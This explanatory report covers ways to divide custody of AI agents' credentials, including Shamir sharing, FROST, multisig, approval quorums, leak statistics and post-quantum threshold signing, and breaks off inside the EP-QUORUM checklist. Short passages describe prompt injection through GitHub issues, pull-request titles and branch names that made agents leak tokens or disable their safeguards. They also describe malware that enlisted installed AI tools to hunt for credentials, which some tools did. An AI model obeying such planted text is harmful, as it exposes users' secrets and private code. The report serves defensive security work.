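# Dividing custody of AI agents' credentials among several people

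## Agent credentials and the ways to divide control of them

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as sending messages, editing code, ordering goods or moving money. A credential is anything that proves its bearer has permission to act in a system, such as a password, an access token, a signing key or a right to charge an account. Whoever controls an agent's credentials therefore controls most of what the agent can do. Dividing custody of a credential means ensuring that no person or agent can use it alone.

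An agent that pays a company's suppliers might hold several credentials. It has an access token for the mailbox where it reads invoices, the right to charge the company's card or bank account, and the signing key to a blockchain wallet from which it pays some suppliers in stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency). If it also maintains its own scripts, it has a token for the site that hosts the code and keys to a cloud account. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine types of credential in skills, the add-on packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. They include API keys (strings that identify a customer's software to an online service), database passwords and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets.

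### Signatures and bearer tokens

A wallet key and a mailbox token are both stored as strings of characters, but they work differently, and that difference determines how people can divide control of them.

A signing key is a secret number. To pay a supplier, the agent's software writes out the transaction, including the payee and amount, computes a signature from the transaction and the key, and sends the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits that transaction. The software never sends the key, and a signature on a $4,000 payment to one supplier cannot be used to pay $40,000 to another.

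A bearer token is a string that software sends in full with each request. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for such tokens, defines it as a token that any party in possession of it can use in any way that any other possessor can, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. A copy works as well as the original, for everything the token permits, until the token expires or its issuer revokes it.

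A group can produce a signature while the key stays in pieces, because several parties can carry out a calculation together without any of them seeing all of its inputs. A mail server, by contrast, has to receive the token itself, so one machine must have the whole string at the moment of use. People can store the token in pieces, but they have to consent before that machine sends the request. Card and bank payment rights usually have the same limitation, since software tends to exercise them through an API key or an access token.

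An access token can be bound to a key held by the client, so that a stolen token is useless alone. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposed design for giving agents credentials that thieves cannot copy, relies on an existing extension that does this. Where a service supports the extension, a group could in principle divide the key, but most tokens in circulation are not bound to one.

### Three arrangements

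The oldest idea is to divide the stored secret into shares. *Split knowledge*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes dividing a key into *n* shares, any *k* of which restore it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it except possibly its length. This method is called secret sharing, and the rule for restoring the key is a *k*-of-*n* threshold. Vault, a HashiCorp program that stores passwords and keys, uses it by default. Vault encrypts its data under one key, encrypts that key under a root key, and encrypts the root key under an "unseal key" that is kept only as shares. When Vault starts, enough operators must enter their shares for the software to rebuild the unseal key and open the store. Vault then gives secrets to any program with the right permissions, with no further action from the operators. Secret sharing works for any kind of credential, including bearer tokens,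 but it protects the secret only until someone rebuilds it.

Several people can sign jointly through a threshold signature or a multisig account. In a threshold signature, each holder keeps a share of a single key and uses only that share to compute a partial result. The partial results combine into one ordinary-looking signature. NIST (2026), in a call for submissions of threshold schemes, covers decryption and key generation on the same principle. Elsewhere, NIST describes the advantage of this approach as never having to reconstruct the key. A multisig account achieves a similar effect without the special mathematics. Each holder has a complete key, and the account acts only when holders of *k* of the *n* keys have signed.

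The two forms differ most after a theft. Porechna (2026) points out in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* that holders of threshold shares can refresh them on a schedule, which makes a stolen share useless, whereas a leaked multisig key works until the account's owners replace it. However, multisig shows which holders signed, while a combined threshold signature can hide this. Both forms require the system receiving the agent's requests to check signatures, which is the case for the supplier agent's wallet but not its mailbox.

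The remaining arrangement keeps the credential whole and in one place, but allows its use only after enough people approve. Porechna describes how custodians of digital assets do this now. A rule engine, typically inside a tamper-resistant device, checks each approver's signature over the intended transaction and counts the approvals. Once there are enough, the engine signs the transaction with a master key. The approvers hold no part of that key. They form an approval quorum, which is a set of distinct people who have each approved the same exact action, in the number that a policy requires. The same method can protect a bearer token, with a separate program keeping the cloud token and attaching it to the agent's request only after the approvals arrive. The drawback is that this concentrates trust, since in Porechna's account anyone who compromises the rule engine and its master key bypasses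 the quorum entirely.

Arrangements that look identical, with several people each guarding a string of characters, can give those people different powers. When a company sets Vault to open automatically with the help of an outside service, the operators receive "recovery keys", which are split into shares and require a threshold number of them to be used. But HashiCorp warns that recovery keys cannot decrypt anything and are "purely an authorization mechanism". If the outside service fails, even all the recovery-key holders together cannot open Vault.

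A completed threshold proves only that *k* shares took part in a calculation. A holder may have put a share on a server that answers every request automatically, or may have entered it when Vault last started, weeks before the agent drew up the payment. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (Tacl, Koepp and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a company that sells payment controls, treats custody and authority as independent because reaching the signing threshold does not establish that the organisation authorised the payment, and a valid corporate approval does not by itself create a blockchain signature. A finance director may be entitled to approve payments without holding a share, and an engineer who holds one may have no authority to approve them.

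Their remedy is to compute a short fingerprint of the payment's details, such as the payee, amount and asset, and have the approvers consent to that fingerprint. The wallet then rejects any transaction that does not match, so the consent covers only that exact payment. This cannot prove that the approver opened the invoice, and Ganesan, whose design has a similar step, concedes that only user studies can show whether people review such prompts carefully.

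### The dangers that divided custody is meant to meet

An agent can do damage because it makes a mistake, such as misreading an invoice, or because someone has compromised it. The most common way to compromise an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls the ordinary wallet, which anyone holding the key can control alone, a poor fit for autonomous agents.

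An employee who alone holds a key is also a risk, because they can use it to steal, and a criminal can threaten or bribe them. Threshold Network, which has an interest in selling a solution, argues in *No Single Point of Failure* that a single keyholder is a single point of both compromise and coercion. If the employee dies, resigns or loses a laptop, the company suffers a lockout, meaning that it cannot use the credential and may be unable to control an agent that is still running.

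Raising the threshold gives more protection against dishonest holders but less against missing ones. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, *k* − 1 dishonest holders cannot use the credential on their own, and *n* − *k* holders can disappear without locking out the rest. Two-of-three tolerates one dishonest holder or one missing holder. Three-of-three protects against two dishonest holders, but losing any one holder locks everybody out, so a lockout is more likely than with a single holder.

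| Arrangement | Compromised or mistaken agent | Dishonest or coerced person | Loss of the only person with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cut into shares | Little help once the software has rebuilt the secret for the agent's use | Stops fewer than *k* holders, but not whoever controls the machine that rebuilds the secret | Yes, if *k* is less than *n* |
| Joint signing | Yes, if the agent cannot reach *k* alone and the other holders examine each transaction | Stops fewer than *k* holders | Yes, if *k* is less than *n* |
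| Approval quorum | Yes, if the gate runs outside the agent and covers the action | Stops fewer than *k* approvers, but not whoever administers the gate | Partly: the other approvers can still consent, but cannot restore a credential that the gate has lost |

All of these methods depend on the holders being independent of one another. Anyone who bribes or coerces enough of them can defeat multisig, threshold signing and Porechna's own scheme. Porechna calls independence an assumption "that no authorization cryptography replaces". Three holders who report to the same manager may provide less protection than three independent ones.

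### How exposed agents' credentials are

Most agents today have none of these arrangements. According to Ganesan, they inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, and these are mostly bearer secrets. According to survey figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

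The best-known measurement covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools through small programs called MCP servers. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) found that 88% of the open-source servers examined require credentials. It also found that 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived and rarely replaced, while 8.5% use OAuth, the standard method for issuing limited tokens. These figures are less reliable than their frequent repetition suggests. Skverer's team collected 5,205 code repositories, about 30% of which did not contain a real server, and had a language model classify the rest from their README files without examining the code. The model could not identify the type of credential used by 26.4% of the servers. Still, the gap between 53% and 8.5% is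 so wide that even a good deal of misclassification would not close it. One reason for the gap is that many of the services people want to connect do not support OAuth, so the tools require a long-term key, often kept in a configuration file (Trail of Bits, *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, 2025).

Such keys leak. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, from GitGuardian, a company that sells leak detection, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on the hosting site GitHub in 2025. That was 34% more than the year before, but the number of code submissions rose by 43%, so the rate per submission fell slightly. Leaked secrets for AI services rose faster, by 81%, to about 1.28 million. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. More than 64% of the leaked credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

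Agents add another way for credentials to leak. Chen and colleagues tested 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found leaks in 520 of them, or 3.1%. The typical cause was a debugging line that prints a key to the screen. This is a minor fault in ordinary software, but agent frameworks feed printed output back into the model's context, where anyone who can converse with the agent may be able to extract the key. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of posts by AI agents on the social network Moltbook, reports 572 strings that looked like API keys across 101 agents. The study found these by pattern matching, so some may be dummies.

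SecurityWeek's *Over 6,700 Private Repositories Made Public in Nx Supply Chain Attack* reports that in August 2025 attackers used a single publishing token to release eight malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The malicious code searched developers' machines for credentials and posted them to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, about half of them still valid when the company checked. The code also tried to use AI tools installed on the machines to search for credentials. It targeted these tools on 366 systems, but many refused, and a tool wrote the requested file on only 95. About a day later, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. The security firm Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian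 counted 10,767.

Shai-Hulud, a worm that first appeared in 2025, steals publishing tokens for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and uses them to insert itself into other packages the victim maintains. GitGuardian examined data from 6,943 machines hit by the worm's second wave and found 33,185 unique secrets, each present in about nine places on average. Of those machines, 59% were automated build servers. When the worm returned in August 2026, it searched specifically for the credentials of AI tools, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reported over 400 compromised packages; TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites a later count, by the security firm Aikido, of at least 868. According to Elastic's analysis, the worm could republish a victim's packages only if the stolen npm token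 allowed publishing without a second authentication factor. Requiring a second factor was therefore enough to block republishing, even though the token's owner would normally be the one to provide it. It did not stop the worm from using a stolen token for a GitHub App to add malicious files to as many as 50 branches of each repository within reach. A developer who opened such a repository in Claude Code or the editor VS Code could then be infected.

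An attacker can misuse a credential without stealing it. Alongside Nx and Shai-Hulud, Ganesan describes three cases in which attackers worked through the agent. In 2025 a malicious issue posted to a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. Nobody needed to steal a token, because the agent already held one that covered everything the user could reach. In 2026 a crafted title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents running in automated build systems and made them leak secrets from those systems. The third case is a group of exploits that used crafted branch names to extract tokens, or used settings files in a repository to switch off the agent's safeguards.

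All five cases involve compromised agents or machines, and none involves a corrupt or unavailable credential holder, so they support only part of the argument for dividing custody. Ganesan also judges how each case would have gone under the proposed design, but only qualitatively, because no full implementation exists yet. For the three attacks through agents and for Nx, the protection would come from narrower permissions, policy enforced outside the agent and keys that cannot leave the hardware. Human approval of each action matters only against Shai-Hulud, where the design requires a single approver.

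## What secret sharing and threshold signatures guarantee

### Shamir's scheme

Adi Shamir published the standard method of secret sharing in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To let any two of three people recover a secret, a dealer (whoever starts with the secret) picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each person a different point on it.

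Suppose the secret is 11 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The dealer picks a slope at random from 0 to 16 and gets 7, so the line is *f*(*x*) = 11 + 7*x*. The three shares are:

- *f*(1) = 18, which leaves 1
- *f*(2) = 25, which leaves 8
- *f*(3) = 32, which leaves 15

The first and third holders can recover the secret. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3 the line rises by 14 in two steps, so its slope is 7. Going back one step from the first share to *x* = 0 gives 1 − 7 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. Any other pair of holders gets the same answer.

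The same calculation can be written as a weighted sum. For holders 1 and 3 the weights are 10 and 8, and 10 × 1 + 8 × 15 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. These weights, called Lagrange coefficients, depend only on which holders take part, not on the secret, and joint signing relies on this.

A single holder learns nothing about the secret from their share. The first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 1 modulo 17. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 1, a secret of 5 would mean a slope of 13, and a secret of 11 would mean a slope of 7. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so the share gives no reason to prefer one secret over another. A faster computer would not help. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. Most other cryptography is weaker because it relies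 on some calculation being too slow to finish.

The guarantee depends on details that a careless programmer can get wrong. If the dealer never used a slope of 0, the first holder could rule out 1 as the secret. If the dealer used ordinary whole numbers instead of remainders, the second share would be 25, the secret plus twice the slope, and its holder would know the secret is odd.

For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line. In general, a threshold of *k* uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, which can be determined from *k* points but not from fewer. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number of about 77 digits. George Blakley independently published another scheme in 1979, in which each share is a plane and the secret is one coordinate of the point where enough planes meet. Its shares are *k* times as long as Shamir's, which are the same length as the secret.

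Holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret. They add a random line that passes through zero, such as 5*x*, and the shares 1, 8 and 15 become 6, 1 and 13. The new shares still give 11, but a thief who took the first share before the change and the third share after it would calculate 12. Replacing shares only provides this protection if the holders delete their old ones.

### Removing trust in the dealer

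Shamir's scheme assumes that the dealer is honest. If the dealer gave the third holder 14 instead of 15, holders 1 and 2 would still recover 11, but holders 1 and 3 would recover 3. Nobody would notice until they needed the secret. A holder who submits a false share during recovery can also make the result wrong.

Verifiable secret sharing lets the holders check their shares. In Paul Feldman's 1987 version, the dealer also publishes disguised copies of the secret and the slope. With powers of 64 modulo 103, for example, the secret 11 becomes 64¹¹ = 14 and the slope 7 becomes 64⁷ = 34. The second holder, whose share is 8, computes 64⁸ = 13 and checks that 14 × 34² is also 13. The third holder's correct share, 15, passes the equivalent test, while an incorrect share of 14 fails.

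Anyone could work back from 14 to 11 by trial because these numbers are so small. With numbers of realistic size, working backward means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which has no known fast solution on ordinary computers. Feldman's check therefore weakens the guarantee, since plain shares hide the secret from everyone but the published values hide it only from people who cannot solve that problem. Other versions avoid discrete logarithms by using hash functions, which turn any data into a short fingerprint.

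An honest dealer still knows the whole secret, and a thief could steal it from the dealer's machine. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each holder picks a random line, sends every other holder one point on it, and adds the points received to one from their own line. If the three holders pick 4 + 2*x*, 9 + 10*x* and 15 + 12*x*, the lines add up to 11 + 7*x* modulo 17. The first holder adds 6, 2 and 10 to get 18, which is 1 modulo 17. The shares are the same as before, but nobody has chosen or seen the secret, 11.

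A participant who waits to see what the others contribute might be able to steer the result. Porechna's custody design, which uses this kind of setup, therefore requires all participants to commit to their random numbers before anyone reveals anything, and assumes at least one of them is honest.

### Signing with the key in pieces

Some signature schemes are much easier to compute jointly than others. The Schnorr signature is the simplest in common use. The signer has a secret key *s* and a public key *S* = *s* × *B*, where *B* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is fast, but undoing it means solving another form of the discrete logarithm problem.

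To sign a message, the signer picks a random number *r*, called a nonce, which must never be used again. The signer computes *R* = *r* × *B*, and then hashes *R*, the public key and the message together to get a number *c*, called the challenge. The signature consists of *R* and

*z* = *r* + *c* × *s*

Anyone can check it by testing whether *z* × *B* = *R* + *c* × *S*.

This equation is linear in the key. The secret *s* is multiplied only by *c*, which is public, and never by another secret. Since *s* is a weighted sum of the shares, each holder can compute one part of *z* alone, and the parts simply add up. Suppose that holders 1 and 3 from the earlier example want to sign, the challenge is 3, and their nonces are 5 and 2:

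- Holder 1 computes 5 + 3 × 10 × 1 = 35, which leaves 1.
- Holder 3 computes 2 + 3 × 8 × 15 = 362, which leaves 5.
- The parts add up to 6.

A single signer with the key 11 and the nonce 7 would compute 7 + 3 × 11 = 40, which also leaves a remainder of 6. Neither holder has revealed a share, because the nonce masks it.

An attacker who takes part in many signing sessions at once can exploit this simple version. The attacker chooses nonces after seeing those of the honest signers, then combines their answers into a signature on a message that the honest signers never agreed to sign. *RFC 9591* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a protocol that prevents this attack, called FROST (short for Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold).

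In the first round of FROST, each signer picks two nonces and publishes a commitment to each (the nonce multiplied by *B*). In the second round, a coordinator sends every signer the message and all the commitments. Each signer hashes these together with the group's public key to get a "binding factor", multiplies the second nonce by it, and computes a share of the signature much as in the example above. Because the binding factor depends on the message and on everyone's commitments, an attacker cannot use a signer's share for a different message or a different group. The coordinator adds up the shares to get a signature that passes the same check as one person's, so the system that receives it needs no changes.

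According to Connolly and colleagues, a dishonest coordinator and *k* − 1 dishonest holders cannot together forge a signature if the shares were securely generated and discrete logarithms are hard to compute. They can still block one, because a signing session succeeds only if every participant follows the protocol. A single signer can do this by refusing to sign or sending a malformed share. The coordinator can identify a malformed share and try again without the signer who sent it.

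Nonces are the most dangerous part of the implementation. If a signer uses the same nonce with two different challenges, anyone who sees both answers can subtract one from the other to cancel the nonce and find the signer's share. Ordinary Ed25519, a common Schnorr-type scheme, avoids the need for fresh randomness by calculating the nonce from the message. Doing the same in FROST would let an attacker recover the key, so every signer needs a good source of random numbers for every signature.

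FROST cannot check whether a payment is sensible, so Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check what they sign and do not act "as signing oracles for arbitrary messages".

ECDSA, the scheme that ordinary Ethereum accounts use, is harder to compute jointly. Its equation has the form

*z* = (*h* + *q* × *s*) ÷ *r*

where *h* is the hash of the message and *q* is a public number derived from the nonce. Dividing by the nonce causes the difficulty. As *Improving security for users of decentralized exchanges through multiparty computation* (2021) explains, no single party may know the nonce, since that party could work out the key from the finished signature. But holders cannot divide by a number that exists only in pieces by each dividing by their own piece. Modulo 17, dividing 1 by 2 gives 9 and dividing 1 by 3 gives 6, which add up to 15, while dividing 1 by 5 gives 7.

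The equation also multiplies two secrets, the key and the inverse of the nonce. If two holders have pieces *a*₁ and *a*₂ of one secret and *b*₁ and *b*₂ of the other, the product includes *a*₁ × *b*₂, which neither of them can compute alone. To compute such terms without showing each other their pieces, they need an extra protocol and usually proofs that everyone followed it. Even so, *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes efficient threshold ECDSA protocols, including one that needs only two rounds, as extensively studied and deployed.

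### Threshold signatures compared with multisig

A multisig account doesn't need secret sharing or threshold signatures, because each holder signs with a complete key and the account counts the signatures. Whether a company uses multisig or one of these schemes affects what it can find out after a bad payment.

Only multisig leaves proof in the payment itself of which keys approved it. With a threshold signature, the operator can keep a separate log of which members signed, as in the custody pattern that IPTF last reviewed in April 2026 on an Ethereum website. But such a log is only as reliable as the people who run it, and it has no entry for a signature that *k* holders make by combining their shares outside the normal software. The proof that multisig leaves is an advantage for payments by an agent, because the company may later need to know who consented.

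The same evidence also reduces privacy. A multisig account on a public blockchain typically shows how many keys exist, how many are needed and which ones signed. This helps a criminal decide whom to threaten. A threshold signature hides these details but, as IPTF points out, it does not hide the payment itself.

Multisig accounts and threshold signatures also differ in how they handle a change of members. In a programmable multisig account, the current holders approve a transaction that replaces one key with another, and the old key can immediately no longer approve transactions. In simpler designs, where the account's address depends on the keys, the holders have to move the money to a new account. With a threshold signature, the holders issue new shares and the public key and address stay the same, but anyone who collects enough old shares, including a departed member's, can still sign.

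According to IPTF, joint signing also has three disadvantages compared with keeping the key in one secure device. It adds delay from several rounds of network messages, requires more infrastructure to run and monitor, and creates dependence on a vendor's protocol and software.

### Why a bearer token gains less

People can split a bearer token into shares for storage, but some machine still has to send the whole string whenever the agent uses it. If the supplier agent checks its mailbox every few minutes, its machine has the complete token almost all the time, and a three-of-five rule for the stored shares adds little protection.

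The other techniques in this section do not help much either. Refreshing the shares leaves the token unchanged, so a stolen copy still works. Distributed key generation is impossible because the service creates the token and sends it whole to the customer. Verifiable sharing lets shareholders confirm that their shares are consistent, but not that the dealer deleted the original.

Secret sharing is more useful for bearer secrets that people need rarely, such as the recovery code for an administrator's account. The holders can assemble the code, use it once and replace it. Some services issue short-lived tokens in exchange for a signed request. A group can sign that request jointly, so the long-term key stays in pieces and a thief who steals a token can use it only until it expires.

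### Choosing *k* and *n*

If the holders are independent, binomial sums show how much a higher threshold lowers the risk of theft and raises the risk of lockout. Let *p* be the chance that a thief obtains a given holder's share within a year. The chance that exactly *i* of the *n* shares are stolen is C(*n*, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. The sum of these chances from *i* = *k*, the threshold, to *n* is the chance that a thief can use the credential. For lockout, *p* is the chance that a holder loses a share, and the sum starts at *n* − *k* + 1, the smallest number of losses that leaves fewer than *k* shares.

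Suppose each share independently has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost. Under a two-of-three rule, the chance that a thief gets exactly two shares is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%, and the chance that a thief gets all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, for a total of about 0.73%. Lockout requires losing at least two shares, so it has the same probability.

| Rule | Theft | Lockout | Theft or deception, with a 1% shared cause |
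|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% | 1.72% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 14.3% | 1.01% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.11% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 3.2% |

The 5% is illustrative, but the pattern holds for any small probability. Two-of-three reduces both risks about sevenfold compared with a single holder, and three-of-five reduces them about fortyfold. Three-of-three almost eliminates theft but nearly triples the risk of lockout. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun a 2025 election because one of three trustees lost a key under a three-of-three rule. Adding holders without raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Two-of-five makes lockout very unlikely, but it makes theft about three times as likely as two-of-three does because a thief has more people to choose from.

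Refreshing the shares can reduce the risk of theft further, since a thief then has to collect *k* shares between one refresh and the next. If each share's 5% annual risk of theft is spread evenly over the year and the holders refresh every quarter, the annual risk under two-of-three falls from 0.73% to about 0.19%. Refreshing does not help against an attacker who stays on a holder's machine and copies each new share.

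The last column of the table drops the assumption that the holders are independent. It adds a 1% chance that one shared cause deceives or compromises all of them. They might all use the same wallet software, which shows them a false payment, or the same administrator might control all their laptops. If *P* is the risk from independent thefts, the total is

0.01 + 0.99 × *P*

The total cannot fall below 1%, however small *P* becomes. A ten-of-ten scheme has the same minimum as a two-of-three scheme because the shared cause affects every holder.

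Shared risk changes which improvements are worth making. Moving from two-of-three to three-of-five cuts the independent risk by 84% but the total risk by only 35%. Moving to four-of-seven would reduce the total from 1.11% to 1.02%. Keeping three-of-five and halving the shared risk, for example by giving some holders different devices and software, would reduce it to about 0.62%. The risk of lockout has a similar floor, since a single faulty update or failed supplier can make every share unavailable.

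### The move to post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could break Schnorr signatures and ECDSA by solving the discrete logarithm problem and calculating the signing key from the public key. No choice of *k* prevents this, because the attacker doesn't need any shares. IPTF rates this risk as high for threshold custody. Multisig with the same signature schemes is also vulnerable, although the attacker would have to calculate *k* keys.

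The problem became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now intend to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Three days before the joint report, they had joined six other companies, including Google and Microsoft, in supporting US government guidance to make the same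 move as soon as possible (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

The companies did not say which algorithms are weak, so the announcement does not show that anyone can now forge a Schnorr or ECDSA signature. Shamir's scheme is unaffected because its secrecy does not depend on any problem being hard to compute. The weaknesses could affect the systems around the shares, such as the encryption that protects them on their way to the holders, or Feldman's published values. If a signature scheme is among the weak algorithms, dividing the key would offer no protection, since the attacker would start from the public key. In the table's terms, a mathematical break is a shared cause. Groups who sign jointly should therefore plan for a change of signature scheme, which is harder for them than for a single signer.

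The main replacement is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. It is based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its central equation looks like Schnorr's, with a random part plus a challenge multiplied by the key, but the values are long lists of numbers that all have to stay small. If a result falls outside certain limits, the signer discards it and starts again, because it could reveal something about the key.

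De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini (2026), in *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures*, explain why this is difficult for a group. The check involves secrets that nobody has in full, and discarded attempts can leak information that a single signer would have kept private. Shamir's weights are also an obstacle because they can be any size up to the modulus, so multiplying a share by its weight produces a large number where the scheme needs a small one. An attacker who collects enough such answers from one holder across different signing groups can solve for that holder's share.

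There are several ways around these problems, and each has a price:

- **More noise.** Signers can hide the key behind larger random numbers and skip the check. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* gives the resulting signature size as about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the standard size, and software that expects standard ML-DSA rejects it.
- **Different shares.** Signers can use a form of secret sharing with small weights. According to De Sclavis and colleagues, the number of pieces in the simplest version is C(*n*, *k* − 1). That is 10 for three-of-five but 167,960 for ten-of-twenty.
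- **More communication.** Signers can carry out the check jointly on their shares. Kao and Chang (2026), in *TALUS*, list one existing scheme that takes 16 to 29 rounds of messages for each signature.

Kao and Chang propose a scheme that needs two rounds, or one with a secure hardware enclave. They noticed that for about 32% of nonces the problematic check cannot fail, whatever the key and the message, so the signers can find suitable nonces in advance. The signatures pass as standard ML-DSA, but each one leaks a little about the key, so the group has to switch to a new key pair after about 16,000 signatures. At 50 payments a day, the supplier agent would reach that limit in less than a year. The two-round version also requires *n* to be at least 2*k* − 1, which allows two-of-three and three-of-five but not three-of-three.

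The other main NIST standard, SLH-DSA, uses only hash functions, which have no linear structure for a group to exploit. Porechna cites a 2026 proof that no threshold protocol can treat the hash function as a black box. The holders would have to compute the hash jointly, step by step, and Porechna calls the overhead prohibitive.

Standards for joint signing are still some way off. NIST has listed 60 preview submissions in response to its call for threshold schemes, including FROST, several versions of threshold ECDSA and at least three of threshold ML-DSA. Full submissions come later, and NIST had not confirmed their deadlines when it last updated the list. Some candidates depend on new signature schemes. One is a threshold version of HAWK, with a preview dated September 2026. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly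 weakens HAWK.

Multisig avoids the difficulty, since each holder can sign with ordinary ML-DSA, but the signatures are large. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) gives ML-DSA signatures as 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level, while an Ed25519 signature takes 64. Three approvals at the middle level need almost 10 kilobytes, which is trivial for a company's own server but expensive on a blockchain that charges for space.

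Porechna's design from July 2026 is a compromise between multisig and threshold signing. Each member signs an approval with an ordinary signature of any kind, and the members use threshold mathematics to produce a separate value called a seal. They jointly generate two secret numbers, *a* and *b*, in advance for each operation and divide both with Shamir's scheme. To approve an operation, they hash its details to get a number *h*, and each member computes *a* × *h* + *b* with their own shares in place of *a* and *b*. Any *k* of these results combine into the seal.

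Suppose we work modulo 17, with *a* = 3, *b* = 6 and *h* = 5. The seal should be 3 × 5 + 6 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17. If holder 1 has shares 7 and 8, and holder 3 has shares 15 and 12, the same formula gives results of 9 and 2. Combining these with the earlier weights gives 10 × 9 + 8 × 2 = 106, which is also 4 modulo 17.

The program that guards the asset checks the members' signatures, checks their shares against commitments from the setup, and combines the results into the seal. It then marks that pair of secrets as used. Because the seal does not depend on the signature scheme, a member can move from ECDSA to ML-DSA by registering a new key. Members can switch at different times, but an approval is only as secure as the weakest scheme its signers use. Preparing 10,000 operations for 20 members takes about 12 megabytes of data from each member.

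The seal also gives some protection that multisig lacks. A thief who steals *k* signing keys can empty a multisig account, but under Porechna's design the thief also needs the members' shares. This protection is lost if the members whose keys were stolen have already approved something with the same pair of secrets, because approving reveals their shares for that pair. It is also weaker if a member keeps their signing key and shares on the same laptop, because one break-in takes both.

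The main limitation is that an ordinary blockchain account or website would not recognise the seal as a signature. The asset has to be controlled by a program that can check the seal, such as a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). Alternatively, a secure device can hold a complete master key and sign once the seal is valid, but then the whole key is in one place again. Porechna's proofs assume that the attacker chooses which members to corrupt before setup, and the published software is a demonstration that still uses pre-quantum signatures.

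## Proposed protocols for several people approving an agent's action

A threshold signature proves that enough key shares were used. Companies want to know whether enough people approved a particular action, and in 2026 several designers proposed ways to come closer to proving that. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for approvals by several people. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is one company's individual submission and has no standards status. Revision 04, dated 6 September 2026, expires in March 2027.

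### One payment through EP-QUORUM

EP-QUORUM builds on a companion draft, *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), which gives the example of an agent trying to release a $2.4 million wire transfer. The software writes the transfer as a structured record with the amount, the currency, a fingerprint of the beneficiary's account, the agent's identifier and the policy that applies. It puts the record into a standard format, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and hashes it. Changing the amount by one cent would change the hash.

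A coordinating server then prepares a document for each approver, called an authorization context. It contains hashes of the action and the policy, the approver's identifier, the number of approvals needed, a random number that prevents reuse, and an expiry time, which is 15 minutes after issue in the example. The approver's device must display the payment from the original record, not from a separately written description. The approver unlocks a signing key with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the context. Passkeys for website logins work the same way. The server never has the approver's key, so it cannot forge an approval.

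EP-QUORUM adds the rules about who has to sign. A policy names the eligible approvers and their roles, the number required and whether they must sign in order. In Schrock's example, a programme officer, an authorising official and an inspector general must all approve, in that order. The system that will carry out the action then checks that:

- the policy is complete and in a form the software recognises
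- every signature is valid and covers this exact action under this policy
- every signer is on the roster in the role they claim
- nobody fills two places, and whoever proposed the action fills none
- no two approvals use the same key, which catches one device enrolled under two names
- there are enough approvals, in the right order if the policy sets one
- all the approvals fall within a time window, which is 900 seconds by default

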